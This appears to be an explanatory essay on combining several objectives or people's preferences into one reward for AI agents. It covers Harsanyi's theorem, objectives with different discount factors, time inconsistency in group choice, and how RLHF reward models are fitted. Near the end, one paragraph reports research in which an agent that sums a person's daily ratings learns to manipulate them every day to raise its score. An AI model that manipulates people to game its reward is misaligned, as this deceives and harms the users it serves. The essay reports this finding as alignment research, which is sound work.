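Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a more intuitive account of where the addition comes from. Imagine that a coin decides whether the robot helps both people or neither. Compare this with a coin that decides which one of them it helps. If each person cares only about getting help, both are indifferent, since either coin gives each of them an even chance. The robot must therefore be indifferent too. If helping neither is worth 0, it follows that

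½U(both) = ½U(only Alice) + ½U(only Bob),

so helping both is worth exactly the sum of helping each alone.

If two objectives have Markov rewards and the same discount factor, we can add their utilities by adding their rewards, because a weighted sum of their returns is the return of the same weighted sum of their rewards. Pitis concludes that his axioms justify a weighted sum of rewards in this case, but not when the discount factors differ.

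### Fixed weights and their signs

The weights can't depend on the situation. Suppose the robot can help either Alice or Bob, upstairs or downstairs, and neither person minds where the help takes place. Both people are indifferent between "help Alice upstairs" and "help Alice downstairs", so the robot must value these equally, and the same is true of helping Bob. The robot therefore can't prefer to help Alice when it is upstairs and Bob when it is downstairs, as it might if Alice counted double upstairs, where she works, and Bob counted double downstairs. If Alice needs more help upstairs, her own utilities should reflect that.

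Harsanyi's theorem requires the weights to be the same for every option, which is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) cites Harsanyi in support of positive weighted sums, but its definition lets the weights depend on the utilities of the option being evaluated. It therefore counts the egalitarian rule, which scores an option by its lowest individual utility, as a weighted sum. That rule gives all the weight to whoever is worst off, and this can be a different person for each option.

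The weights on the objectives can be negative unless an additional assumption rules this out, as Harsanyi noted. Pitis deliberately leaves the possibility open. He suggests that if everyone but a sociopath is indifferent between two options, the combined preference may reasonably be the opposite of the sociopath's.

Suppose Bob's utility for tidying falls from 0.5 to 0.2. No two different lotteries over the three jobs now leave both people indifferent, so Pareto indifference requires nothing. A robot that values tidying at 1 and the other jobs at 0 then satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions, with a weight of −3.33 for each person and a constant of 3.33. It prefers tidying to a coin toss between cooking and mending, even though Alice is indifferent and Bob would rather have the coin toss. (With many more outcomes than people, as with whole histories, Pareto indifference always rules something out.)

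A strong Pareto condition prevents this. It requires the combined preferences to rank A at least as high as B if everyone finds A at least as good, and strictly higher if someone also strictly prefers A. Every weight can then be positive. Hänni proves that the first requirement alone is enough to make the weights zero or more.

A condition that applies only when everyone strictly prefers the same option is too weak to guarantee that the combined utility is a weighted sum. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) cites John Weymark for this result. In the original table, for example, Alice's and Bob's preferences are exactly opposed, so they never both strictly prefer the same option, and the condition would allow the robot to value tidying at 7.

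### One person with several criteria

*Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* applies Harsanyi's theorem to a single person who cares about both the fairness and the accuracy of an algorithm. It concludes that this person's overall measure should be a weighted sum of utilities for the two.

The blog post *Harsanyi's trick* objects to this use of the theorem because a criterion may not specify any attitude to risk, so the result can depend on an arbitrary choice of measuring scale. Suppose a robot has to travel 30 km, and one criterion is to travel fast. It can go at a steady 20 km/h, or toss a coin to choose between 10 and 30 km/h. The average speed is the same, so the two options are equally good if utility is measured in km/h. But the steady trip takes 1.5 hours, while the coin toss leads to a trip of 3 hours or 1 hour, an average of 2, so the steady trip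 is better if utility is measured in hours. The consequences of Pareto indifference therefore depend on the unit.

Alice can tell us which gamble she prefers. For an objective like speed, the owner has to decide which gambles would be equally good if only speed were at stake. Without that decision, the theorem gives no reason to add any particular measure of speed to any particular measure of care.

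The theorem supports adding utilities, which may be curved functions of the scores that engineers usually add. This can make a compromise the best choice even when no weighted sum of the scores does. In the earlier example, no weighted sum favoured the steady pace (5 for speed, 5 for care) over both rushing (10 and 2) and creeping (2 and 10). But suppose the scores are certain and the owner's utility for each criterion is the logarithm of its score. With equal weights, rushing and creeping are each worth ln 10 + ln 2 = 3.00, and the steady pace is worth 2 × ln 5 = 3.22.

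### Tossing a coin for the last ticket

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that a weighted sum ignores fairness between people. Suppose the robot has one concert ticket, and Alice and Bob would enjoy the concert equally. With equal weights, giving the ticket to either of them is worth 1, so tossing a coin is also worth 1, and the robot has no reason to toss it. Many people would say it should toss the coin, because that gives both of them a chance. Their view violates independence, as the MaxMin rule did.

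One reply is to include the procedure in the outcome, so that all the axioms still hold. If Bob resents being passed over without a draw, missing the concert that way has a lower utility for him than losing a fair draw. If the difference is 0.2, giving Alice the ticket outright is worth 0.8 and the coin toss is worth 1.

The reply works only if Alice or Bob cares about the procedure. Suppose neither does, and the factory tosses a coin to decide whether the robot will always favour Alice or always favour Bob. Before the toss, each has an even chance of the ticket, just as in a draw at home. Pareto indifference then implies that the two arrangements are equally good, so the designer can't add a bonus for holding the draw at home.

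Another reply is that a robot that prefers tossing a coin to giving Alice the ticket would never stop tossing, because it would face the same choice again each time the coin came up for Alice. But this is only a problem if the robot has no memory. If the state records the toss, the robot can toss once and accept the result.

Diamond's objection is therefore strongest when fairness matters even though nobody affected cares about it. Someone who holds that view can keep independence by making the draw part of the outcome, but must then give up Pareto indifference. If they give up independence instead, no reward can express their preferences, no matter how much information the state includes.

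People who value equal results rather than equal chances object to Pareto indifference more directly. In the table of jobs, tidying gives Alice and Bob 0.5 each, while a coin toss between cooking and mending gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Alice and Bob are each indifferent between the two options beforehand, but an egalitarian prefers tidying because the coin toss always leaves one of them with nothing.

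A rule with a curved function can express this preference. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) combines scores for a person's possible goals into a measure of that person's power. Its axioms, based on work by Gérard Debreu, lead to the form F(f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)), where F and f are increasing but need not be straight lines. If we applied this form to Alice and Bob with f as the square root, tidying would score √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41 before we apply F, and either result of the coin toss would score 1. Pitis explains how such rules relate to Harsanyi's. If both the individual and the combined numbers are expected utilities, f must be a straight line.

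### Do the weights compare people?

Harsanyi presented his theorem as a defence of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark replied that the theorem is about numbers that represent preferences, and that nothing shows these numbers measure well-being. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, Weymark puts quotation marks around "weighted utilitarian" when he describes the rules that Harsanyi derived.

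If the robot's utility is 8u(Alice) + 2u(Bob), we can't tell from the weights alone whether it treats the two people equally, because the weights depend on the units we choose for each person's utility. If we multiply all of Bob's utilities by 10, they represent his preferences just as well, but his weight has to fall from 2 to 0.2 to leave the robot's ranking unchanged. Alice's weight is then forty times Bob's instead of four times. We could equally choose units that make both weights 1, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out.

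Even if we knew how to compare people, maximising the sum of their utilities might not maximise their total well-being. Suppose each person's well-being is the square of their utility. If Alice has a well-being of 100 and Bob has 0, their utilities are 10 and 0. If each has a well-being of 25, their utilities are 5 and 5. The utilities sum to 10 in both cases, so a robot that maximises the sum is indifferent between them, whereas a utilitarian would prefer the first because total well-being is 100 rather than 50.

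Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi on the second point. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" were not precise enough to settle how large one improvement in a person's life was compared with another, so Harsanyi could give them a precise meaning without changing the subject. But she accepts that he established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply formally. They start from a separate utilitarian ranking of riskless options and prove that anyone who obeys Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted version of its sum.

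According to an online comment by Nebel, the philosopher John Broome thinks we compare people's well-being by judging whether a benefit to one counts for more than a benefit to another, which reverses the usual order. Once we have made such judgements, the theorem gives us a common scale.

Someone designing a robot doesn't have to settle whether the result deserves the name utilitarianism, because the weighted sum follows from the axioms either way. But no amount of data about Alice's and Bob's own choices will determine the weights. Broome's proposal doesn't avoid this problem, because the designer still needs another source for the judgements about whose benefit counts for more.

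### When people expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of rain on Saturday and Bob thinks there is a 10% chance. They have to decide whom the robot will serve that day, and a full day of service gives either of them a utility of 1. They could agree that it will serve Alice if it rains and Bob if it doesn't. Each then expects a utility of 0.9, so both prefer this bet to a coin toss, which has an expected utility of 0.5 for each.

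A robot with equal weights is indifferent, because it will serve exactly one person either way and both arrangements are worth 1 whatever the chance of rain. So it fails to prefer an arrangement that both its owners prefer. Philippe Mongin showed in the 1990s, in results that Peitler and Schlag summarise, that when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, their combined preferences can't both satisfy the Pareto condition and maximise expected utility under a single set of probabilities.

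Negotiable reinforcement learning, a framework by Nishant Desai, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, keeps the Pareto condition but lets the weights change. The agent calculates Alice's expected utility with Alice's probabilities and Bob's with Bob's, then maximises the weighted sum. As a result, influence shifts towards whoever made the better predictions. If the initial weights are equal, and Alice gives rain a probability of 0.9 while Bob gives it 0.1, then once it rains the agent acts as if Alice counts nine times as much as Bob. If the week is dry, the ratio is reversed.

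This gives Alice and Bob the bet they both wanted, but Pitis objects that the result is socially suboptimal when the agent knows more than the people it serves. If the robot already knows that it will rain, the agreement gives the day to Alice, and Bob accepts only because he is mistaken. Pitis suggests using one set of probabilities, such as the agent's, to work out what each person would prefer. Harsanyi made a similar allowance in a note to his 1955 paper, saying that one could replace people's actual preferences with those they would have if they were perfectly informed and reasoned carefully.

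Pitis's proposal restores the theorem and seems right for questions of fact, such as the weather. Bob wants a useful robot, and a robot that exploits his mistake about Saturday isn't useful to him. But someone has to decide that the robot's probabilities are better than Bob's. When the disagreement is about something nobody can check soon, such as the long-term effects of a policy, replacing people's beliefs with the robot's takes away much of their say.

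### Choosing the weights

A designer can give an agent a weighted sum of rewards if each objective satisfies the expected utility axioms, all of them use the same probabilities and discount factor, and the designer accepts Pareto indifference. The rewards must also represent utilities on a known scale. Otherwise, someone can gain influence just by reporting larger numbers.

Peitler and Schlag try to determine the weights with further axioms. They require strong Pareto and anonymity (the combined ranking stays the same if two people exchange preferences). They also weaken one of two conditions in Arrow's framework, either independence of irrelevant alternatives or the assumption that removing options doesn't change how the remaining ones rank. If there are enough alternatives, each version allows only one rule. Both rules scale each person's utilities so that their worst option is 0 and their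 best is 1, then add them.

The two rules differ in which options set the ends of the scale. The first uses only the available options. In the kindergarten, those are x and y, so x gets 1 from each of the first four children and y gets 1 from the fifth. Under this rule, x wins 4 to 1 and the fifth child dies. The second uses every possible option in the setting, including those in which one of the first four children dies. On that scale, 1,000 toys are worth almost as much as 1,001, so y scores nearly 5 and x scores 4.

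Using all possible options is better here, but it makes the weights depend on which options someone lists. Suppose having a tidy flat covers 1% of the distance between Alice's worst and best possible outcomes, and 10% of the distance for Bob. Bob's wish then counts ten times as much as Alice's, perhaps only because she dreads some remote disaster. Adding another disaster to the list could change the ratio again. Anonymity requires treating people's preferences alike, but it doesn't imply that the distance from worst to best outcome matters equally to everyone.

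A system that learns one reward from many people's judgements also weights those judgements, even if its designers never chose the weights. Designers who can't justify a choice of weights might prefer to leave some comparisons open. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies how to combine incomplete preferences, which it represents with several utility functions for each person. One option is better for a person only if it ranks higher on all of that person's functions. A ranking of this kind can leave a conflict between Alice and Bob unresolved, which a single expected return can't do.

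## What happens when the objectives discount the future differently?

If two objectives have the same discount factor, a designer can combine them by adding their rewards. But people differ in how patient they are, and one person may want some things soon and others in the long run. In their 2022 workshop paper, *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*, Pitis, Bailey and Ba studied how to combine objectives with different discount factors, and Pitis developed the work in his 2023 paper on diverse time preferences. He proves that when the discount factors differ, a combined objective that satisfies a few plausible axioms can't, in general, be a Markov reward. He also shows that adding one number per objective to the state solves this problem.

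### Play today, work tomorrow

Suppose someone spends each day either playing or working. A day of play pays 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work pays 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Play is therefore the better choice for today taken alone, but the value of future play shrinks much faster than the value of future work. If both objectives have a weight of 1, four courses of action score as follows:

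| Course of action | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, because today is the only day on which play is worth more than the work it replaces. Valued from today, tomorrow's play is worth 0.25 and tomorrow's work is worth 0.27.

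The next morning, the person has the same options as the day before. If both objectives have a weight of 1 again, the table is also the same, so the best plan is still to play today and start work tomorrow. This repeats every morning, so the person plays forever and ends up with a total of 1.00, the worst of the four courses, even though each day's choice was the first step of that day's best plan.

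In the cliff example, a Markov reward with a fixed discount factor could at least make the right behaviour optimal. Here it can't make "play once, then work" the single best course, because the agent is in the same state every day. Such a reward makes play best every day, makes work best every day, or leaves them tied.

### One delay, two discount factors

Pitis asks whether a more flexible reward could help, since his earlier theorem allows the discount factor to vary with the state and action. He assumes that the separate objectives and the combined objective all satisfy the expected utility axioms and dynamic consistency, and that their rankings of plans depend only on the current state. He also assumes Pareto indifference, so by Harsanyi's theorem the combined utility is a weighted sum of the separate ones.

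Under these assumptions, a day's delay must multiply every difference in combined utility by the same number. We can try to find that number by comparing three plans that start tomorrow:

- Plan A is to play once and then always work. It scores 0.5 for play and 2.7 for work.
- Plan B is a lottery with a 90% chance of always working and a 10% chance of always playing. It scores 0.1 for play and 2.7 for work.
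- Plan C is a fair coin toss between always working and always playing. It scores 0.5 for play and 1.5 for work.

A and B are equally good for work, and A is better for play by 0.4. A day earlier, that difference is only 0.2, so the combined discount factor must be 0.5. A and C are equally good for play, and A is better for work by 1.2. A day earlier, that difference is 1.08, so the combined discount factor must be 0.9, which contradicts the 0.5 required by the first comparison.

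The general proof uses the same idea. Let objective i have weight wᵢ, reward Rᵢ and discount factor Γᵢ for taking action a in state s, and let R and Γ be the reward and discount factor of the combined objective. We can write the combined utility of taking a and then following plan Π in two ways. One starts from the weighted sum and applies each objective's own Bellman relation:

U(s, aΠ) = c + Σᵢ wᵢ(Rᵢ + Γᵢ E[Uᵢ(s′, Π)]).

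The other starts from the Bellman relation of the combined objective and then expands its utility as a weighted sum:

U(s, aΠ) = R + Γ(c + Σᵢ wᵢ E[Uᵢ(s′, Π)]).

Now write both equations for another plan, Ω, and subtract. The rewards and constants cancel. If Dᵢ is the difference between E[Uᵢ(s′, Π)] and E[Uᵢ(s′, Ω)], what remains is

Σᵢ wᵢ(Γᵢ − Γ)Dᵢ = 0.

If the two plans differ only for the first objective, every term but the first is zero, so Γ₁ = Γ. Two plans that differ only for the second objective give Γ₂ = Γ, and so on. All the objectives must therefore have the same discount factor as the combined one.

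The proof requires every weight to be nonzero, since an objective with zero weight can have any discount factor. It also requires, for each objective, two plans that differ in value for that objective but are equally good for all the others. If plans can include coin tosses, such pairs exist unless one objective's utility, over the plans available after the action, is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant, as when two objectives always agree. Pitis writes in his thesis that agents with several objectives "may require" non-Markovian rewards, a more cautious conclusion than the one in the workshop paper's title.

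### Weights that change with each step

The way out is to let the combined ranking depend on the past. Dynamic consistency then determines how it must do so. Before the agent takes action a, the part of the combined score that depends on the later plan is

Σᵢ wᵢΓᵢ E[Uᵢ(s′, Π)].

After the action, the agent must still rank the plans in this order, which it will do if each objective's new weight is wᵢΓᵢ. The agent should therefore multiply each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor after every step.

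In the example, one day of play changes the weights from 1 and 1 to 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working every day from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing for one more day and then working scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68. The person therefore starts work on the second day, as planned.

Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change which plan is best, so the new weights can also be

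wᵢΓᵢ/Γ,

where Γ is the discount factor of the combined objective. Pitis's theorem leaves Γ undetermined. If we set it to 0.9, the weight of work stays at 1 and the weight of play falls to 5/9, or about 0.56, after the first day. On the third day, a day of play earns 0.5 × (5/9)² = 0.154, and the agent discounts this by 0.9² to get 0.125. That is exactly what the play objective assigns to it. With Γ = 0.5 the plans would rank the same, but the weight of work would grow by a factor of 1.8 each day and reach about 127,000 after twenty days. A designer would do better to choose the largest of the discount factors, which keeps the weights from growing.

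To turn this into an ordinary reward, the designer adds the current weights to the state. The reward for a step is then the weighted sum of the separate rewards. If every objective has a constant discount factor, the agent can calculate the weights from a count of the steps so far. If the factors depend on the state and action, the agent has to store one number per objective. Either way, it stores far less than the entire history.

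The weights are also easier to maintain than some other kinds of memory. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out that an agent whose state includes the total of its past rewards must keep measuring rewards after training, even if its policy never changes again. In their example, the first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and the agent then chooses between the same two rewards. Its score is the lower of its totals for the two objectives. An agent that knows its first reward can always score 4, while one that doesn't scores 2 on average. Measuring rewards after training can be expensive, because robots in training may rely on motion-capture sensors or thermal cameras that the finished product won't have.

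Vamplew and Foale suggest training a second model to predict the rewards. In the example, it would predict (2, 2) for the first step, which doesn't help with the choice. The agent should therefore train with these predictions from the start, so that it learns to prefer a safer route that always gives (3, 3). Pitis's weights avoid this difficulty because, to update them, the agent needs to know the discount factors for the steps it took but not the rewards it received.

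Pitis supports the method with proofs and numerical illustrations but did not train any agents, so how well a learning algorithm would handle the extra numbers is an open question. The example gives some reason for optimism, because with Γ = 0.9 the weights soon settle at 1 for work and almost 0 for play, and from then on the agent is in practically the same state every day.

### A hotel with two owners

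In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026), two people need a plan with memory even though they receive exactly the same rewards. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. If they expand it, each pays $1 million once, in place of that year's income, and earns $6 million a year afterwards. Alice has a discount factor of 2/3 and Bob has one of 1/3. Their discounted payoffs, in millions, depend on how long they wait before they expand:

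| Years of waiting | Alice | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Forever | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand at once and Bob never would. The highest total comes from waiting two years, which is neither owner's first choice.

The shrinking weights explain the two-year delay. If the expansion is put off by a year, Alice loses 0.67 and Bob gains 1.67, each measured from the moment of the decision. Bob's weight relative to Alice's halves every year, because his discount factor is half of hers. His gain therefore counts as 1.67 at the start and 0.83 after one year, both more than Alice's loss of 0.67. After two years it counts as only 0.42, so expanding is better than waiting another year.

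An agent without memory can't wait for exactly two years, but it could expand with a probability of 1/4 each year, for an expected total of 13.67. This is better than expanding at once or never, though worse than waiting exactly two years. The paper gives 1/4 as the probability of waiting, but the total fits a 3/4 chance of waiting.

Bahmani and colleagues prove that an agent can always achieve the highest total with a non-random strategy that depends only on the current state and the number of steps so far. Their algorithm first finds the best strategy for the most patient person, breaking ties by the preferences of the others in order of patience. The agent should eventually follow this strategy, because any advantage to a less patient person shrinks faster than the corresponding disadvantage to a more patient one. The algorithm then computes when the agent should start following it and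 plans backwards from that step to the first.

Finding the best strategy with a counter takes polynomial time unless two of the discount factors are extremely close together. Leaving out the counter lowers the total and makes the problem harder, because finding the best strategy without memory is NP-hard. In tests on random environments with two people and thirty states, the algorithm took about 0.3 seconds when one discount factor was 1.32 times the other and about 0.01 seconds when it was 16 times the other. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states, up to 2,000. But the algorithm needs the transition probabilities and rewards in advance, so these tests don't show that an agent can learn such a strategy by acting.

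Agents built on language models can also have objectives with different discount factors. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) gives each objective its own factor in its formal model and looks for a policy that chooses actions from the current state. Pitis's theorem implies that such a policy may miss the best compromise unless the state shows how many steps have passed, as a transcript of everything the agent has done so far would. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) replaces the discounted sum of rewards with other summaries, such as the highest reward or the average, and mentions Pitis's result only as future work.

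### Why groups abandon their plans

Economists had found much the same conflict in group decisions. Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective dynamic choice*, study people who all consume the same stream of goods, as citizens do with public parks. If their time preferences differ at all, any Pareto-efficient method of combining their utilities either lets one person decide everything or is time-inconsistent, meaning that the group will make plans it later wants to change.

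Suppose Alice has a discount factor of 0.5 and Bob has one of 0.9, and a planner adds up their utilities. The planner can give each of them 10 today or 13 tomorrow. Waiting is worth 6.5 to Alice and 11.7 to Bob, and since the total of 18.2 is less than 20, the planner chooses the 10 today. If both options are moved ten days into the future, the 10 is worth about 3.5 in total and the 13 about 4.1, because Alice hardly cares about either and Bob prefers to wait. The planner now chooses the 13, but ten days later it will want to switch to the 10, even though Alice always prefers the 10 and Bob always prefers the 13.

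Economists call this pattern present bias. *Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011), an earlier version of the work, proves that adding up utilities always produces present bias when time preferences differ. It also reports laboratory experiments in which some subjects acted as social planners. Three quarters of these planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. About a third behaved as though they were adding up utilities. Since present bias was much more common than adding up utilities, it probably had other causes too.

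The abstract of an even earlier version, Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Time Preferences*, concludes that an individual decision maker who combines several "personalities" must be inconsistent over time. The procrastinator is such a person, with one personality that wants to play and another that wants to work.

Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, came closer to Pitis's theorem. He showed that a social ranking that respects the Pareto principle can be consistent over time and independent of history only if each person's utility is additive and the social utility is a weighted sum of these utilities. For the social preferences to be stationary as well, everyone must have the same constant discount rate. Zuber thought that real people were unlikely to meet these conditions. Pitis's theorem extends the conflict to agents whose discount factors may depend on what they do. His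 solution gives up independence from history, which Zuber required.

In *Collective intertemporal choice: time consistency vs. time invariance*, Millner and Heal argue that inconsistency isn't inevitable for groups. They distinguish two properties that are easy to confuse. Preferences are time consistent if a plan that is best at one date remains best at all later dates, and time invariant if they don't change when all the dates shift by the same amount.

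The procrastinator who gives both objectives a weight of 1 every morning has preferences that are time-invariant, because Tuesday's table is the same as Monday's, but not time-consistent. Shrinking the weights makes the preferences time-consistent, but they then depend on how long ago the plan began. A person with a single fixed discount factor has both properties and never has to choose between them, so Millner and Heal argue that we can't infer from people's own choices which property a group should keep. Pitis, who requires dynamic consistency, would keep time consistency.

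Another approach is to assume that the group will replan and look for a plan that it would never want to abandon, given how it will behave later. *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023) does this for groups that have to decide when to stop something, such as holding an investment. Planning this way doesn't help the procrastinator, because today's choice has no effect on tomorrow's options, and playing today is better than working today by 0.2 whatever the person does later. If later choices don't depend on earlier ones, the only plan the person would never abandon is to play forever.

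Memory changes this because the person can then follow a rule of working as long as they have always worked, and otherwise playing forever. Under this rule, a day of play would lead to a total of 1.00, compared with 3.00 for continuing to work, so the person keeps working. Like Pitis's solution, the rule needs a record of the past. The person also gives up the first day of play, so the total is 3.00 rather than 3.20.

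### Should the first day rule forever?

Under Pitis's solution, the agent always acts on the weights from the first day, adjusted only for the time that has passed. After ten days, a day of play would need a reward above 107, instead of 0.5, to be worth a day away from work. Less extreme discount factors have the same effect more slowly. With factors of 0.99 and 0.95, the less patient objective loses half its relative weight about every 17 steps.

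The result can look arbitrary. Two robots have the same objectives and options and differ only in when someone set their weights. The robot that started ten days ago works today, while the one that started this morning plays.

In the procrastinator's case, a good reply to this complaint is that the commitment also benefits the person by their standards on the second day. A fresh start with equal weights that morning would make one more day of play look better than work, by 3.20 to 3.00. But the person can't have a fresh start on that day alone, and if every later day also gets one, the result is endless play. By the second-day standards, endless play is worth 1.00, while keeping to the original plan is worth 3.00.

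The reply is weaker when the later preferences belong to other people, or when someone's tastes have really changed. If a city set up an agent to manage its water supply for a century, the residents of the first year would set the trade-offs for everyone born later, including how quickly the concerns of the less patient lose influence. Pitis considers two compromises for agents that serve a succession of people or preferences.

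The first is N-step commitment. The agent keeps to one set of preferences for N steps and only then adopts the current ones. If the procrastinator resets the weights to 1 and 1 at these points, each block of N days starts with one day of play and continues with work. Counted from the first day, the totals are:

| Days between resets | Total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 3.04 |
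| No resets | 3.20 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from fairly short commitments. The drawback is that the agent can change direction abruptly at the end of a block. Someone whose preferences appear just after a reset has to wait almost N steps before those preferences count.

Pitis's other compromise, historical discounting, lets old preferences fade gradually. A number η, from 0 to 1, determines how much influence they keep. At η = 0 the agent considers only current preferences, and at η = 1 the original preferences keep their full influence. Pitis calculates the effect in a variant of the example where tastes shift to occasional play over ten steps. The resulting behaviour, valued by the first period's preferences, is worth 2.635 at η = 0, 3.105 at η = 0.9 and 3.200 at η = 1. By that measure, ignoring past preferences loses about 18% of the best possible value, but setting η to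 0.9 loses only 3%.

These figures measure only the first period's loss. To choose η, the designer must also decide how much that loss matters compared with what later periods gain, and no consistency axiom determines the answer. Any η below 1 gives up some dynamic consistency, because the agent will sometimes depart from a plan it made earlier.

The economics of generations has a similar problem. Pitis cites John Ferejohn and Talbot Page, who in 1978 applied conditions like Arrow's to an endless series of generations. If the social ranking must also be stationary, the first generation becomes a dictator. Pitis also cites Graciela Chichilnisky, who in 1996 proposed axioms under which neither the present nor the future may dictate. An ordinary discounted sum lets the present dictate because, for any two futures of unequal value, there is a date after which nothing that happens can change their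 order. A ranking by long-run averages lets the future dictate, since changes to any finite number of generations don't affect it. Chichilnisky's criterion adds a term for the very long run to a discounted sum. This protects distant generations as a group, but doesn't determine which generation should give way in a particular conflict.

The Pareto principle can also be adapted. According to *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024), Feng and Ke found a modified Pareto condition in 2018 that is compatible with people who discount at fixed rates. Under their condition, the preferences of future generations also count, so a planner may overrule a preference that everyone alive today shares if their descendants disagree. This freedom makes it easier for the planner to be consistent.

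An agent can also favor different objectives at different times. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) calls this temporal pluralism. In its example, an AI assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, the assistant counts how often each friend has had their preferred food, and the final score is the product of all these counts.

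With two friends and twenty dinners, taking turns gives counts of 5 and 5 at the first check and 10 and 10 at the second, for a score of 5 × 5 × 10 × 10 = 2,500. If one friend chooses the first ten restaurants and the other chooses the last ten, the counts at the first check are 10 and 0, so the score is 0. The rule therefore prevents the assistant from making one friend wait too long, which a sum of the final counts would not do. Klassen and colleagues note that an agent needs some memory to score well. Like other egalitarian rules, this one breaks Pareto indifference. Over ten dinners, taking turns scores 25 and tossing a coin once to decide who makes all ten choices scores 0, though each friend can expect 5 choices either way.

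Any rule that trades satisfaction in one period against satisfaction in another needs a common scale for the two, even if both periods belong to the same person. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show what can go wrong when an agent adds up the satisfaction a person reports at each moment. Suppose a person rates each day at 1 if an AI system leaves them alone and at 0 if it manipulates them. Manipulation changes their standards for the next day, when they rate being left alone at 10 and being manipulated at 9. Daily manipulation therefore earns 9 a day from the second day on, while never manipulating them earns 1 a day, so an agent that adds up the ratings will manipulate them every day. Carroll and colleagues argue that the agent should respect the person's judgement, because they prefer being left alone under both sets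 of standards.

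## Do reward models learned from human judgements meet these conditions?

The examples so far assumed that somebody knows each person's utilities and discount factors. Companies that train chatbots don't have this information. They show people two replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to people's choices. The reward model scores any reply, and the companies then train the chatbot to write replies that score highly. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

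### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), a rater chooses A with probability

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The probability that a rater chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The same formula can estimate the gap from raters' choices. If 75 of 100 raters choose A over B, the gap that fits is ln(75/25) = 1.10.

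With more replies, the scores have to fit all the comparisons at once. Suppose 75% of raters also choose B over C. The two gaps add up to 2.20, so the formula predicts that 90% will choose A over C. If only 75% do, no scores fit exactly. Training then minimises the total of −ln(the predicted probability of each choice a rater made). This gives a gap of 0.76 between A and B and the same gap between B and C, which predicts 68% for A over B, 68% for B over C and 82% for A over C.

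Such data can come from raters who are certain of their rankings, for example, if 75 rank the replies A, B, C and the other 25 rank them C, B, A. The formula treats disagreement as random error that becomes rarer as the gap grows, but these 25 people would disagree however large the gap was.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the formula to train agents that act over time. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards for its steps. With about an hour of human feedback, agents learned behaviours such as a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

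### What the choices leave out

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem derives utilities from preferences between lotteries. Raters usually compare two definite outputs, so their choices don't test independence or continuity. The distance between two scores instead reflects how often people choose one output over the other, which is different from a distance in utility. The customer who gave tomorrow's parcel a utility of 0.7, between 1 for today and 0 for a lost parcel, always chooses today over tomorrow and tomorrow over a loss, but so would a customer who gave it 0.1. These distances matter in training because they determine whether a chatbot that alternates between superb and terrible replies earns more reward on average than one whose replies are always decent.

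The raters' choices don't test completeness either. Christiano and colleagues let raters say that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't be compared. They kept the ties but dropped the incomparable pairs, and the fitted reward still ranked the clips in those pairs. Ranking clips by score also always gives a transitive order, even if the raters' preferences aren't transitive.

Adding up the rewards in a clip without discounting assumes the additivity axiom. Christiano and colleagues note that this could be read as assuming the rater doesn't care when things happen within the clip, and that it would also be reasonable to use a discount factor or infer the rater's own. Over two seconds the difference is probably small. But if a designer trains the agent with a discount factor of 0.99, an event 200 steps away counts for only 13% of its value, and no rater has expressed that time preference.

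Comparisons between clips of equal length also can't determine the reward's zero point. Adding 1 to the reward for every step doesn't change which clip the model predicts raters will prefer, but it can make an agent prolong its task, as happened when the delivery robot earned 1 for every approved step. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero by convention, not from the raters' judgements.

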